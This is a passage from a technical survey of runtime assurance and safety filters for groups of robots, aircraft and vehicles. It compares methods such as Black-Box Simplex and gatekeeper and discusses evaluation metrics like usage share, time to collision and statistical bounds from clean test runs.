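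With ten Dubins followers, ReachRTA takes 114 milliseconds per decision, which is more than twice the 50-millisecond time step, even if every vehicle has its own computer. On one computer, the 20-second scenario took 462 seconds. SimRTA barely fits within the time step if each vehicle has its own computer. Its time per decision grew tenfold with ten times as many followers, so its total computing time grew a hundredfold. Only car following still took little computing time, about 30 milliseconds for all five followers under ReachRTA.

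### Twelve robots crossing a circle

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex, in which the monitor always keeps a checked list of commands in reserve, on groups whose members must all cross the same point. In the first case study, robots start at rest, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each must reach the opposite side. The robots are modeled as double integrators in the plane and must stay more than 1.7 units apart.

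Both controllers plan for the whole group by numerical optimisation. The untrusted controller drives the robots to their targets, and the safety controller drives them out of the circle. Mehmood and colleagues deliberately made both unreliable by cutting the optimisation short. In a run with seven robots, the safety controller produced a list that would have made two paths cross. The monitor rejected it, and the robots followed the stored list to safety.

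The harder test had twelve robots. The monitor rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all twelve robots reached their targets. The smallest separation was 1.724 units, just above the limit of 1.7.

This margin is so small because the simulation was exact. In a test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues added an uncertainty of 0.1 to positions and velocities, which is four times the margin in the twelve-robot run. The monitor then had to check a growing region around each robot instead of a single path. The check took only about 1.5 milliseconds, or 2 milliseconds when disturbances at every step replaced the added uncertainty.

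However, the monitor's test for permanent safety can miss robots that come too close without their paths crossing. The test simulates the command list and then checks that the robots' straight paths from that point on do not cross. Suppose one robot moves forward at 1 unit per second, and another starts 5 units ahead and 0.5 units to its left, moving further left at 0.1 units per second. Their paths never cross, but after five seconds the robots are only 1 unit apart. The published runs did not expose this problem, probably because the safety controller sends the robots outwards in different directions.

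### F-16s heading for the same point

The second case study uses the 16-variable F-16 model. The aircraft start on a circle at the same altitude and a speed of 807 feet per second, and the untrusted controller sends each one straight across, so they would all meet in the middle.

The safety controller uses the early ACAS Xu networks, which issue turn advisories for one aircraft and one intruder. Mehmood and colleagues adapted them to groups by having each aircraft run the networks against every other aircraft and follow the advisory for the closest one. They compared using these networks alone with using them inside Black-Box Simplex, whose monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

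| Aircraft | Circle diameter | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Advice designed for two aircraft does not simply extend to groups. With three aircraft, the networks let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

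With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Mehmood and colleagues count the closer pass as the better result because the aim is to keep the aircraft apart while interfering with the untrusted controller as little as possible. The networks kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, turning them further from their direct routes than the 1,500-foot requirement called for. Black-Box Simplex let them fly nearly straight and intervened only to preserve the required distance.

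This judgement holds only if the required distance already includes enough room for errors. With fifteen aircraft, the group cleared the 1,500-foot requirement by half a foot, which an F-16 covers in less than a millisecond, and the simulation had no wind, sensor error or delay. The requirement is still 1,000 feet above the near-collision limit, and engineers can change it without retraining anything. In a seven-aircraft test, two aircraft came within 277 feet of each other under the networks' control alone. Black-Box Simplex kept the group safe with required distances of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, and the aircraft flew closer together at each shorter distance.

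The monitor's final check is sounder than the one for the robots. At the end of a command list, all aircraft must be nearly level and every pair must have been moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft that are already moving apart will continue to do so if they fly straight at constant speed.

Computing time could be a problem for large groups. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. Simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would therefore take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. If the check finished late, the aircraft would stay on the stored list and the untrusted controller would not be used. Simulating the aircraft in parallel would cut the check to about one second.

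### One rule for everyone or one rule each

Black-Box Simplex and the Fleet scenario both rely on a central monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) describes both central and separate safety filters for a group of spacecraft inspecting another. A central filter has access to the position and intended command of every spacecraft, so it can enforce all the limits together. With separate filters, each spacecraft can operate independently. It has access to the others' positions but not to their intended commands.

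*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot its own untrusted controller, safety controller and switching rule, so some robots can use the untrusted controller while others use the safety controller. Each rule uses only the states of the robot and its neighbours.

The design begins with a recoverable set for each pair. Two robots that can each brake at *a* and are closing at speed *w* can stay *d* apart if their present distance is at least

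*d* + *w*²/(4*a*).

The denominator is 4*a* instead of the 2*a* in car following because both robots can brake. A barrier function turns this condition into a limit on the two robots' combined commands. The robots cannot coordinate how to meet this limit, so the design assigns half of it to each robot. The combined limit is met if both robots stay within their halves.

A robot switches to the fallback if the worst possible commands could take it and a neighbour out of the recoverable set within one time step. It switches back only when the margin is several times larger, which prevents it from switching rapidly back and forth. The fallback picks the command that increases safety fastest, giving most weight to the limit closest to being violated.

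Mehmood and colleagues state a theorem that the group stays safe if every pair starts in its recoverable set. The three robots at the beginning of this section meet that condition, yet no set of commands can keep them 2 m apart. The proof assumes without justification that each robot can always find one command that satisfies its half of every pairwise constraint, so the theorem needs to include this as a condition.

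In one simulation of the design, fifteen robots had to form a flock using standard rules that make each robot match its neighbours' motion, approach their centre and avoid crowding. Without protection, the flock took about 40 seconds to settle, and until then robots repeatedly came closer together than the permitted 2 units. Protection prevented these violations and shortened the settling time to about 18 seconds. The robots spent an average of only 2.47 percent of the time on the fallback. In a second simulation, four robots passed safely through a series of waypoints, although their untrusted controllers did not take the other robots into account.

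### Sharing the work of avoidance

An equal split can require too much braking from one vehicle. Suppose two robots' braking must total 4 m/s², but one can contribute only 1 m/s² because it also has to avoid a wall. A central rule could assign 1 m/s² to this robot and 3 m/s² to the other. The equal split assigns 2 m/s² to each, so the first robot has no admissible command.

In *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024) let the shares vary. The robots keep extra variables that add an amount to one robot's share and subtract the same amount from its neighbour's. The total does not change, so the pair remains safe whenever both meet their adjusted shares. By exchanging these variables with their neighbours, the robots gradually approach the commands a central optimisation would produce. The method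 assumes that some joint solution exists in every state, so it would not keep the three robots safe either. Mestres and colleagues tested it in simulation and on real wheeled robots moving in formation.

Another approach makes only one vehicle responsible for avoidance in each encounter. If every aircraft in a group of twenty must avoid every other, each has 19 limits to satisfy, for a total of 380. Making one aircraft in each pair responsible reduces the total to 190. Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters*, point out that as limits accumulate, an aircraft may find no command that satisfies them all, or may not find one in time. They use an auction to assign responsibility according to how much effort avoidance would require from each aircraft.

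### Planning within radio range

*R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) has the largest group in these tests, with up to 128 simulated Dubins vehicles, which fly at constant speed and cannot stop. It uses a distributed version of gatekeeper, the method that searches for the latest safe moment to switch. Each vehicle always has a committed plan, which follows its route for a while and then enters a holding circle where it can stay forever.

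A vehicle can communicate only within a limited range, so it needs to know that nobody beyond that range can hit it. The method achieves this by keeping each plan, including the holding circle, within a distance *R* of the point where the vehicle made it. The vehicle that is now planning can therefore move at most *R* from its present position. Another vehicle made its plan earlier and may now be at one edge of its own region, so it can still move up to 2*R*. If the vehicles must stay δ apart, two of them can conflict only if they are now within

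3*R* + δ

of each other. A radio range of this length is enough. In the main simulations, the range was 16 units and δ was 0.5, which allowed each vehicle to plan about 5.16 units ahead.

To change its plan, a vehicle collects its neighbours' committed plans and searches for a new plan that conflicts with none of them. If it finds none, it keeps its old plan, as in the original gatekeeper, and other vehicles' later plans must not conflict with it. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two neighbours change their plans at the same moment. Vielmetti and colleagues leave realistic communication to future work.

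Five runs of each setting produced no recorded safety violations. With 128 vehicles in a city-like environment, 97 percent reached their goals, while the others blocked one another. With 32 vehicles, replanning took an average of 1.4 milliseconds. Replanning time depends on the number of neighbours in range (4.7 on average), not on the size of the fleet.

The planner tested for comparison optimises each vehicle's path over a limited time but keeps no permanent fallback. At the shortest radio range, its safety rate fell from 87.5 percent with four vehicles to 37.5 percent with sixteen. At ten times that range, it was safe in every case with fourteen vehicles but in only 75 percent of cases with sixteen. Sometimes no safe path was left by the time another vehicle came into range.

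The number of vehicles alone is a poor measure of how hard a test is. The 128 vehicles share an area of about 100 by 100 units, and each must keep only 0.5 units clear. The twelve robots in the Black-Box Simplex test share a much smaller circle and must stay 1.7 units apart. Relative to the required separation, each of the 128 vehicles has about 35 times as much room as each robot, before subtracting the space taken up by buildings.

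*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (Vielmetti, 2025) describes a related design that is closer to the Fleet scenario. Followers fly in formation behind a leader through a simulated three-dimensional city. The leader follows a path that planners have already shown to be safe, and every follower can leave the formation and fall back onto this path, which keeps the followers clear of the buildings and one another. The design had no collisions in 100 random trials, a better result than either a barrier function or an optimising planner achieved. The Fleet scenario differs in that its fallback has no path already shown to be safe.

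Both designs make vehicles share their plans or follow a known path. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) removes the exchange of plans, so each vehicle uses only what it can observe of the others' current states. Its guarantees also cover vehicles with nonlinear dynamics but assume the vehicle model is exact.

### Training with a filter and flying without one

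A central filter can be fast enough for a team of twenty robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports one that took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty, within a control period of 50 milliseconds. If computation time grows with the number of pairs, and so with roughly the square of the team size, the filter would reach 50 milliseconds at about 34 robots. It also needs the state and intended command of every robot, which may be a greater difficulty than computation time.

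Gadipudi and colleagues therefore use the filter only during training and then remove it. A standard training method is not enough for this. Three robots trained with one behind the filter had collisions in 98 percent of runs without it. The filter had corrected every unsafe command during training, so the consequences never occurred and the learning algorithm rated those commands too highly.

The method learns only from the commands the robots carried out. It also trains the network to copy the filter in artificial near-collision states, because the filter would otherwise keep such states out of the training data. The resulting policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size, and uses only what each robot senses nearby.

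On the scenes used for training, this policy had no collisions in 1,800 runs, a third of which involved a single robot. Gadipudi and colleagues then tested the policy trained with three robots in larger teams. It had no collisions with up to eight robots, but with twenty robots and random starts and goals, 3.3 percent of runs had a collision. Although that rate is low for a team nearly seven times the size of the one in training, it is high for a system with no monitor to intervene, especially since the central filter would still have run in time.

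The paper proves that if the network's commands never differ too much from the filter's, the robots can cross their safety margin only by a limited amount, and the error does not build up over time. This bound is useful for robots whose command sets their speed directly. For double integrators, the corresponding bound can use up most of the margin, so Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests. They also flew the policies on teams of three and five small quadrotors among obstacles. In 17 of 18 flights, every quadrotor reached its goal without contact.

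Training with a filter has fewer drawbacks if the filter stays on afterwards. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), which includes simulated air taxis, policies trained with the filter consistently performed better than those trained without it. With the filter active, safety violations occurred only in training runs that began in an unsafe state.

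## What the usual measures show and what they hide

A switching rule can do well on one measure and poorly on another. In the fleet, ReachRTA used the untrusted controller more than RLRTA did, but took 140 times as long to make each decision. Researchers usually report some of these seven measures.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage share | Steps under the untrusted controller ÷ all steps | 130 of 200 steps: 65% |
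| Number of switches | Count of steps whose controller differs from the previous step's | Untrusted, untrusted, safety, safety, untrusted: 2 |
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of distance ÷ closing speed during the run | 12 m at 4 m/s: 3 s |
| Minimum separation | Smallest distance during the run | 30, 12 and 18 m: 12 m |
| Violation share | Runs that enter the unsafe set ÷ all runs | 2 of 100 runs: 2% |
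| Decision time | Time for one decision, compared with the control period | 20 ms in a 50 ms period: on time |
| Task performance | Depends on the task, for example mean distance from the leader | 9, 10 and 14 m: 11 m |

### Usage share is not performance

Engineers run an untrusted controller because they hope it will perform better, so the usage share often stands in for performance. The two versions of RLRTA that Miller and colleagues trained show how much usage and performance can differ. The table compares the version rewarded for using the untrusted controller with the one rewarded for its position near the leader, over the 100 random runs of each scenario.

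| Scenario | Usage share, rewarded for use | Usage share, rewarded for position | Mean distance, rewarded for use | Mean distance, rewarded for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 65.3% | 5.6% | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| Dubins | 56.6% | 13.3% | 176.9 | 222.8 |
| Dubins with obstacles | 52.5% | 48.2% | 376.6 | 372.7 |
| Aircraft | 89.0% | 59.5% | 391.1 | 387.5 |
| Fleet | 46.8% | 47.2% | 275.6 | 275.8 |

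In car following, the first network used the untrusted controller almost twelve times as much as the second, but their mean distances from the leader differed by only 6 percent, and the second network's was better.

Mean distance also doesn't measure how steadily a follower keeps its distance. A follower that stays 10 m behind the leader has the same mean distance as one that spends half its time at 5 m and half at 15 m. Because the untrusted controller overshoots its target, the first network may have followed much less steadily than a reader would infer from the averages. Time in the target region would have been a better test, but the results cover only usage, mean distance and violations.

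Even a good measure of performance needs a comparison with the unprotected system. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) simulate a pilot and an automatic assistant jointly controlling the pitch of an F-16. A safety filter limits the assistant's commands. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistant | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time filter was active |
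|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% | 57.7% |
| Commands amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% | 97.2% |

With the filter, the error was nearly the same in both cases, but the filter was active for much more of the time in the second and had a different effect. It removed more than half of the normal assistant's benefit, and it kept the faulty assistant from making the aircraft unstable. Some of the lost benefit was intentional, because the filter is meant to keep the pilot's workload close to what it would be without help.

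### A stricter check can lead to more use

In the Dubins scenario with an obstacle, ReachRTA had a higher usage share than SimRTA despite its stricter check. This can happen because an early intervention changes which states come next. At a fork, for example, an intervention could determine whether a car takes the main road or enters an alley.

| State | Safety controller leads to | Untrusted controller leads to | Lenient rule chooses | Strict rule chooses |
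|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | Main road | Alley | Untrusted | Safety |
| Main road | Main road | Main road | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Alley | Alley | Crash | Safety | Safety |

The strict rule blocks the untrusted controller wherever the lenient rule does, and also at the fork. But over ten steps from the fork, the untrusted controller's usage share is 90 percent under the strict rule and 10 percent under the lenient one. The strict rule intervenes once and then leaves the untrusted controller in charge on the main road, while the lenient rule lets it act once and then has to use the safety controller to hold the car in the alley.

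Both rules are safe. The lenient one uses the largest recoverable set, which contains all three states in the table, while the strict one uses a smaller set that contains only the fork and the main road. The largest set therefore permits the most commands in any state, but it does not guarantee the most use of the learned controller over a run.

The same distinction applies to the filter-inactive set, which includes states the vehicle never visits, whereas the usage share depends on how often the vehicle visits each state. Kim and colleagues write that a larger set means the filter "intervenes less often". Here, however, the lenient rule is inactive in two of the three states and intervenes nine times in ten steps, while the strict rule is inactive in only one state and intervenes once.

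This explanation fits the obstacle results, but the published usage shares aren't enough to confirm it. Confirming it would require comparing the paths the follower took under the two rules.

A related effect appears when a filter can adjust commands by any amount. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. An ordinary barrier-function filter makes the smallest safe correction at each step. The paper's filter must satisfy the same safety limit, but it also uses a neural network to estimate how much correction the rest of the flight will need. An error in that estimate can therefore cause unnecessary correction without breaking the limit.

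In one quadrotor flight, the first command was already safe, so the ordinary filter left it alone, but the new filter changed it, with a squared correction of 0.72. Over all 90 steps, the squared corrections added up to 218.0 for the ordinary filter and 93.6 for the new one. The new filter also kept the quadrotor at least 0.217 m from the obstacles, compared with 0.062 m for the ordinary filter. Across 100 starting states, the new filter reduced the average total from 200.5 to 101.3, and its total was lower in every case.

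### Number and size of interventions

Two runs with the same usage share can feel very different to a passenger. If each controller acts in 100 of 200 steps, the run may contain anywhere from 1 to 199 switches. A low switch count is not necessarily good, because a rule that hands over to the safety controller at the second step and never hands back also switches only once. The count also gives the same weight to a barely noticeable change of command as to a jump from full acceleration to full braking.

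*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) proposes measuring the size of a filter's interventions as well as their number. The correction at each step is the difference between the requested and the applied command. A step counts as corrected if the correction is at least a chosen percentage of the applied command, 10 percent in the paper's tests. The total size is the square root of the sum of squared corrections, so corrections of 3 and 4 give a total of 5. The paper measures chatter in the same way, using the rate of change of the applied command between steps.

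The test used a small drone whose controller commanded it to fly beyond its permitted area. One filter minimised only the next correction, while the other minimised the corrections over ten predicted steps. The figures are averages over five flights.

| Measure | One-step filter | Ten-step filter |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected steps, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |
| Total size of corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |
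| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
| Rate of change of the command | 30.26 m/s | 6.18 m/s |

The ten-step filter left 61 percent of commands unchanged, compared with 85 percent for the one-step filter. But its corrections were smaller, and the drone's swings near the boundary shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 cm. Ranking the filters by the share of commands left unchanged would put the one-step filter first, even though it was jerkier. Chatter, or rapid changes of command, can also affect safety because it may take the drone into conditions that its model doesn't describe well.

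### Time to collision

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) explains that time to collision depends on an assumed model of the vehicles' motion. The usual model assumes constant speed and heading. If the predicted paths never meet, the time to collision is infinite.

Time to collision assumes constant speeds, which can make a situation look safer than it is. Suppose the leader drives at 20 m/s, and a follower at 25 m/s is 30 m from the unsafe ball. The time to collision is 6 seconds. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the follower does not react, the follower enters the ball after 3.1 seconds. A variant called modified time to collision takes acceleration into account, but it still needs a forecast of what the leader will do.

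Time to collision gives no warning when the gap is constant or growing. A follower 1 m from the ball that matches the leader's speed has an infinite time to collision, but if the leader brakes at 3 m/s², the follower enters the ball in about 0.8 seconds. Very slow closing speeds also make the value uninformative, so *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, leaves out pairs of vehicles closing at 0.5 feet per second or less.

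Leaving out runs with an infinite minimum time to collision can distort averages. Suppose one rule's minimum times in three runs are 1 second, 2 seconds and infinity, so the average of the finite values is 1.5 seconds. A better rule removes the danger from the second run, so its times are 1 second, infinity and infinity. Its average is then 1 second, which makes the safer rule look worse.

*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) also used post-encroachment time because it could not calculate a time to collision for pedestrians who were not on a collision course. Post-encroachment time runs from when the first road user leaves the crossing point until the second arrives there. If a pedestrian leaves that point half a second before a car reaches it, the post-encroachment time is 0.5 seconds, even if their predicted paths never led to a collision.

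Two situations with the same time to collision can also require very different braking. To remove a closing speed *w* within a gap *g*, the follower must brake at *w*²/(2*g*), which equals *w* divided by twice the time to collision. With a time to collision of 1 second, a follower closing at 2 m/s must brake at 1 m/s², and one closing at 20 m/s at 10 m/s². A car that can brake at no more than 3 m/s² can avoid only the first collision. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) lists the deceleration needed to avoid a collision as a separate type of safety measure.

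Finally, a minimum describes a single instant. Suppose one run dips to 0.9 seconds for one 0.05-second step, while another stays at 1 second for ten seconds. The first run counts as more dangerous by this measure, although the second spends 200 times as long close to a collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* covers two measures that add up danger over time. The first, time exposed, is the total time spent below a chosen threshold. The second also accounts for how far below the threshold the values fall.

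### Minimum separation

Distance remains informative when vehicles are moving apart, and during a run it can also be predicted. Write **p** for the other vehicle's relative position and **v** for its relative velocity. If neither vehicle changes speed or direction, *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) gives the time and distance of their closest approach as

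time = −(**p** · **v**)/|**v**|² and distance = |**v** × **p**|/|**v**|.

Suppose a second aircraft is 100 m ahead of the first and 30 m to its left, and its relative velocity is 20 m/s, opposite to the first aircraft's heading. They will be closest in 5 seconds, at 30 m. If the unsafe radius is 20 m, the second aircraft never enters the unsafe set and the time to collision is infinite. If the radius is 50 m, it enters after 3 seconds, before the closest approach. If the relative velocity is reversed, the formulas still give a minimum distance of 30 m, but at −5 seconds. The closest approach is in the past, and the aircraft are 104 m apart and separating.

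Aviation systems often require both a short time and a small distance before they alert. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, alerts when both the time to closest approach and the projected miss distance fall below their thresholds. For two aircraft in cruise, *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) applies a standard under which safe separation is lost when the projected horizontal miss distance is at most 4,000 feet, the approximate time until they pass is at most 35 seconds, and the vertical separation is at most 450 feet.

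The recorded minimum distance also depends on how often the simulator measures it. At a relative speed of 400 m/s, the distance between two aircraft can change by 20 m in a 0.05-second step. If they collide halfway between two measurements, the recorded minimum is 10 m. Autenrieb and colleagues also checked the straight segments between their measurements, which lowered the ordinary filter's smallest clearance from 0.062 to 0.060 m. The difference was small because the quadrotor moved slowly.

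Vehicles can keep a large minimum separation and still fail at their task, as aircraft would if they circled far apart forever. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) therefore also reports timeouts, or runs in which any aircraft takes more than 1,000 seconds to reach its destination. The study counts close encounters at two thresholds, 4,000 and 2,000 feet, because the two systems it tests follow different standards, so an encounter at 3,000 feet counts only under the 4,000-foot threshold.

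### Decision time

The average decision time can hide late decisions, which arrive after the next control step has begun. If 99 decisions take 10 milliseconds each and one takes 500, the average is 14.9 milliseconds, well within a 50-millisecond control period. But during the slow decision, a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m without a new command.

RTAEval can report minimum and maximum decision times, but Miller and colleagues published only averages for their example scenarios. Autenrieb and colleagues give both averages and maxima. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead took 25 milliseconds on average and 81 at most, while their own filter took 3.3 milliseconds on average and 38 at most. Both were fast enough for the simulation's 150-millisecond time step. With a 50-millisecond time step, the planning filter would have missed at least one deadline, even though its average time was only half the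 step. Decisions could also take longer than the recorded maximum in another run or on another computer.

Late decisions often have no consequences in a simulation because the simulator pauses the vehicles until the decision is ready. In RTAEval's 462-second run with ten followers, for example, the vehicles still received a decision at every step, as if it had taken no time. If the later fleet test worked the same way, ReachRTA avoided violations there with decisions that took effect instantly, although each took 876 milliseconds to compute. The simulator would have to keep the vehicles moving during that time to measure how the delay affects safety.

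### What 100 clean runs prove

A violation share counts a brief, shallow entry into the unsafe set the same as a head-on collision. It also depends on the starting states, since including states from which a violation is unavoidable raises the share for every rule. Even if a test records no violations, the true rate may be well above zero.

Suppose each run independently has a probability *p* of a violation. The chance that *N* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 percent:

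*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N*.

RLRTA and ReachRTA both had no violations in 100 random runs of each scenario. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is then 2.95 percent, so the data for any one scenario are compatible with a violation in about one run in 34. The data also don't show which rule is safer. A rule that fails in 2 percent of runs has a 13 percent chance of having no violations in 100 runs, so one rule could be far more dangerous than the other.

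Solving the formula for *N* gives the number of clean runs needed for a chosen bound:

*N* = ln 0.05/ln(1 − *p*).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 1 percent takes 299 runs without a violation, and a bound of one in a million takes 2,995,731. In RTAEval, that many car-following runs with one follower would take about 15 hours on a single computer under SimRTA, and that many ground avoidance runs would take about 3.7 years under ReachRTA. If one violation occurred, the one-in-a-million bound would require about 4.7 million runs in total.

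The bound applies only to the distribution that the test samples. For the retrained neural driver of Prebet and colleagues, 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.3 percent. The unsafe regions they found later are consistent with this bound, because dangerous starts can be rare in a random test and common elsewhere. This may also explain ReachRTA's violation in a chosen car-following variant.

The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the system because it passed. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may have tuned a system to pass this kind of test. Suppose an engineer tests 20 networks, each of which fails in 3 percent of runs. Each has only a 4.8 percent chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, but if the results are independent, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one will pass. The engineer needs to test the chosen network on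 new runs.

Researchers in civil aviation faced the same difficulty in the 1990s. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) recounts their argument that confidence in very low failure rates must come partly from evidence other than a record of safe operation. For runtime assurance, that evidence could be a proof about the switching rule.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the two kinds of evidence. The method considers every probability distribution consistent with what engineers can justify believing before the test, and adopts the most pessimistic result. Suppose engineers are 90 percent sure that a proof covers the real system, in which case the system never fails. The most pessimistic assumption puts the remaining 10 percent of probability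 on a failure rate just above one in a million, where failures are hardest to detect. About 747,000 clean runs would then reduce the probability of a rate above one in a million to 5 percent, compared with three million runs without the proof. After only 100 clean runs, the probability would still be almost exactly 10 percent.

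## When two results can be compared

Suppose rule A keeps the untrusted controller in charge for 80 percent of a run and rule B for 60 percent. We can conclude that rule A is less intrusive only if both runs had the same untrusted controller, safety controller, starting states, lookahead length, vehicle model and computer, and the monitor had the same information about the state. Each of these can also change the percentage.

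Unequal set-ups can account for most of a published improvement. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate comparisons of ordinary and "safe" reinforcement learning using the original code. They found three inconsistencies that favoured the safe methods. Some studies gave the ordinary learners a wider range of starting states. Some kept the simulation running after a crash, so the ordinary learners also had to learn to recover from one. Others tuned the new method's settings but not the old one's. When they corrected for these differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

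### The two controllers

Any sensible rule has a usage share of 100 percent if the untrusted controller always stays far behind the leader, but every safe rule has to intervene if the controller speeds toward the leader. Usage shares measured with different untrusted controllers are therefore a poor basis for comparing rules.

The untrusted controller can differ between tests that are meant to compare something else. When Jäger and colleagues compared one fallback with two in simulation, the untrusted controller drove at 1 m/s with only the slower fallback and at 1.5 m/s in the other tests. Therefore, only the comparison between the faster fallback alone and both fallbacks together isolates the effect of adding a fallback. In that comparison, the average deviation at the time of the switch rose from 0.39 m to 0.44 m.

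The choice of safety controller can reverse a ranking. Kim and colleagues simulated a car driving at 10 m/s towards obstacles on a patch of black ice, which the car detects only once it is on the ice. Every trial used the same untrusted controller, which ignores obstacles. The table shows the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the filter without an admissible command. A policy barrier function uses the predicted path of one fallback to limit commands, but does not require that fallback to be safe forever.

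| Method | Fallback: full braking | Fallback: left lane change | Fallback: right lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| gatekeeper | 78% | 76% | 82% |
| Backup barrier function | 62% | 34% | 35% |
| Policy barrier function | 78% | 30% | 14% |

With full braking, the policy barrier function ties for the worst result, but with a right lane change it has by far the best. Researchers who tested only braking would have recommended the backup barrier function.

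Some methods need different fallbacks by design. Black-Box Simplex needs a safety controller that outputs a list of commands, and a policy library needs several fallbacks. Forcing every method to use the same fallback would remove part of what makes these methods work, which is a good reason to allow different ones. The comparison is then between pairs of a rule and a fallback. That may be enough for an engineer choosing a complete system, but a researcher who credits the rule needs a further test that changes only the rule.

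Kim and colleagues ran such a test. Their policy library had no failures on the ice, but both its fallbacks and its selection rule differ from those of the methods in the table. They therefore also tested a version with the same library that chooses the smallest immediate correction instead of the fallback that leaves the widest range of commands. This version failed in 34 percent of trials. In a simulated hospital corridor, where a robot had to enter a room to let stretchers pass, the original version succeeded in 86 percent of trials and the altered one in 1 percent. The library's success depended heavily on the selection rule, not only on having several fallbacks.

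### Starting states

Miller and colleagues report usage shares that show how much the choice of starting states can matter. The table compares their three chosen variants with averages over 100 runs with random parameters.

| Scenario | ReachRTA, variants | ReachRTA, random runs | RLRTA, variants | RLRTA, random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 12–19% | 19.5% | 54–72% | 65.3% |
| Dubins | 20–36% | 7.4% | 48–53% | 56.6% |
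| Dubins with obstacles | 76–78% | 77.9% | 49–54% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft | 65–66% | 48.1% | 86–89% | 89.0% |

In the Dubins scenario, RLRTA used the untrusted controller 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as ReachRTA in the variants, but 7.6 times as much in the random runs. Because the average was 7.4 percent, at most 37 of the 100 random runs can have reached the 20 percent of its worst variant. The starting states may not explain the whole difference, because other parameters, such as the leader's path, may also have been random.

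Averaging over different starts can also reverse a comparison. Suppose rule A has usage shares of 20, 50 and 80 percent from three starts, and rule B has 25, 55 and 85 percent from the same three, so B is better from every start. If a researcher tests A only from the second and third starts and B only from the first and second, A averages 65 percent and B 40 percent. Running both rules from the same starts and comparing them run by run avoids this.

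### Lookahead, vehicle model and computer

Changing how far ahead a lookahead rule predicts usually changes both its usage share and its safety. Suppose rule A reaches 70 percent usage with a one-second lookahead but has violations in 5 percent of runs. With two seconds, it has 50 percent usage and no violations. If rule B has 60 percent usage and no violations, A's usage is higher than B's at one second and lower at two. A fair comparison of usage requires setting each rule's lookahead so that both meet the same safety requirement.

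The lookahead that a rule needs also depends on the vehicle model. Jäger and colleagues tested their delivery robot on a circle of 5 m radius, first in the Gazebo robot simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise included, and then with the real robot. The table shows the largest deviation from the path when they injected steering faults, for which the limit was 1 m.

| Steps predicted | Gazebo, slower fallback | Gazebo, faster fallback | Real robot, slower fallback | Real robot, faster fallback |
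|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8–1.9 m | 2.4–3.3 m | 6.4 m | 5.4 m |
| 5 | 1.0–1.1 m | 1.1–1.2 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 10 | 0.7 m | 0.7–0.8 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m |
| 15 | 0.5 m | 0.4–0.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.5 m |

One-step prediction failed in Gazebo too, though by less than on the robot. The two fallbacks also ranked in opposite orders in Gazebo and on the robot at one step. This reversal is weak evidence because each one-step figure for the robot comes from only six interventions. Still, a ranking from one model may not hold in another, especially if the monitor predicts with the same equations that the simulator uses to move the vehicle.

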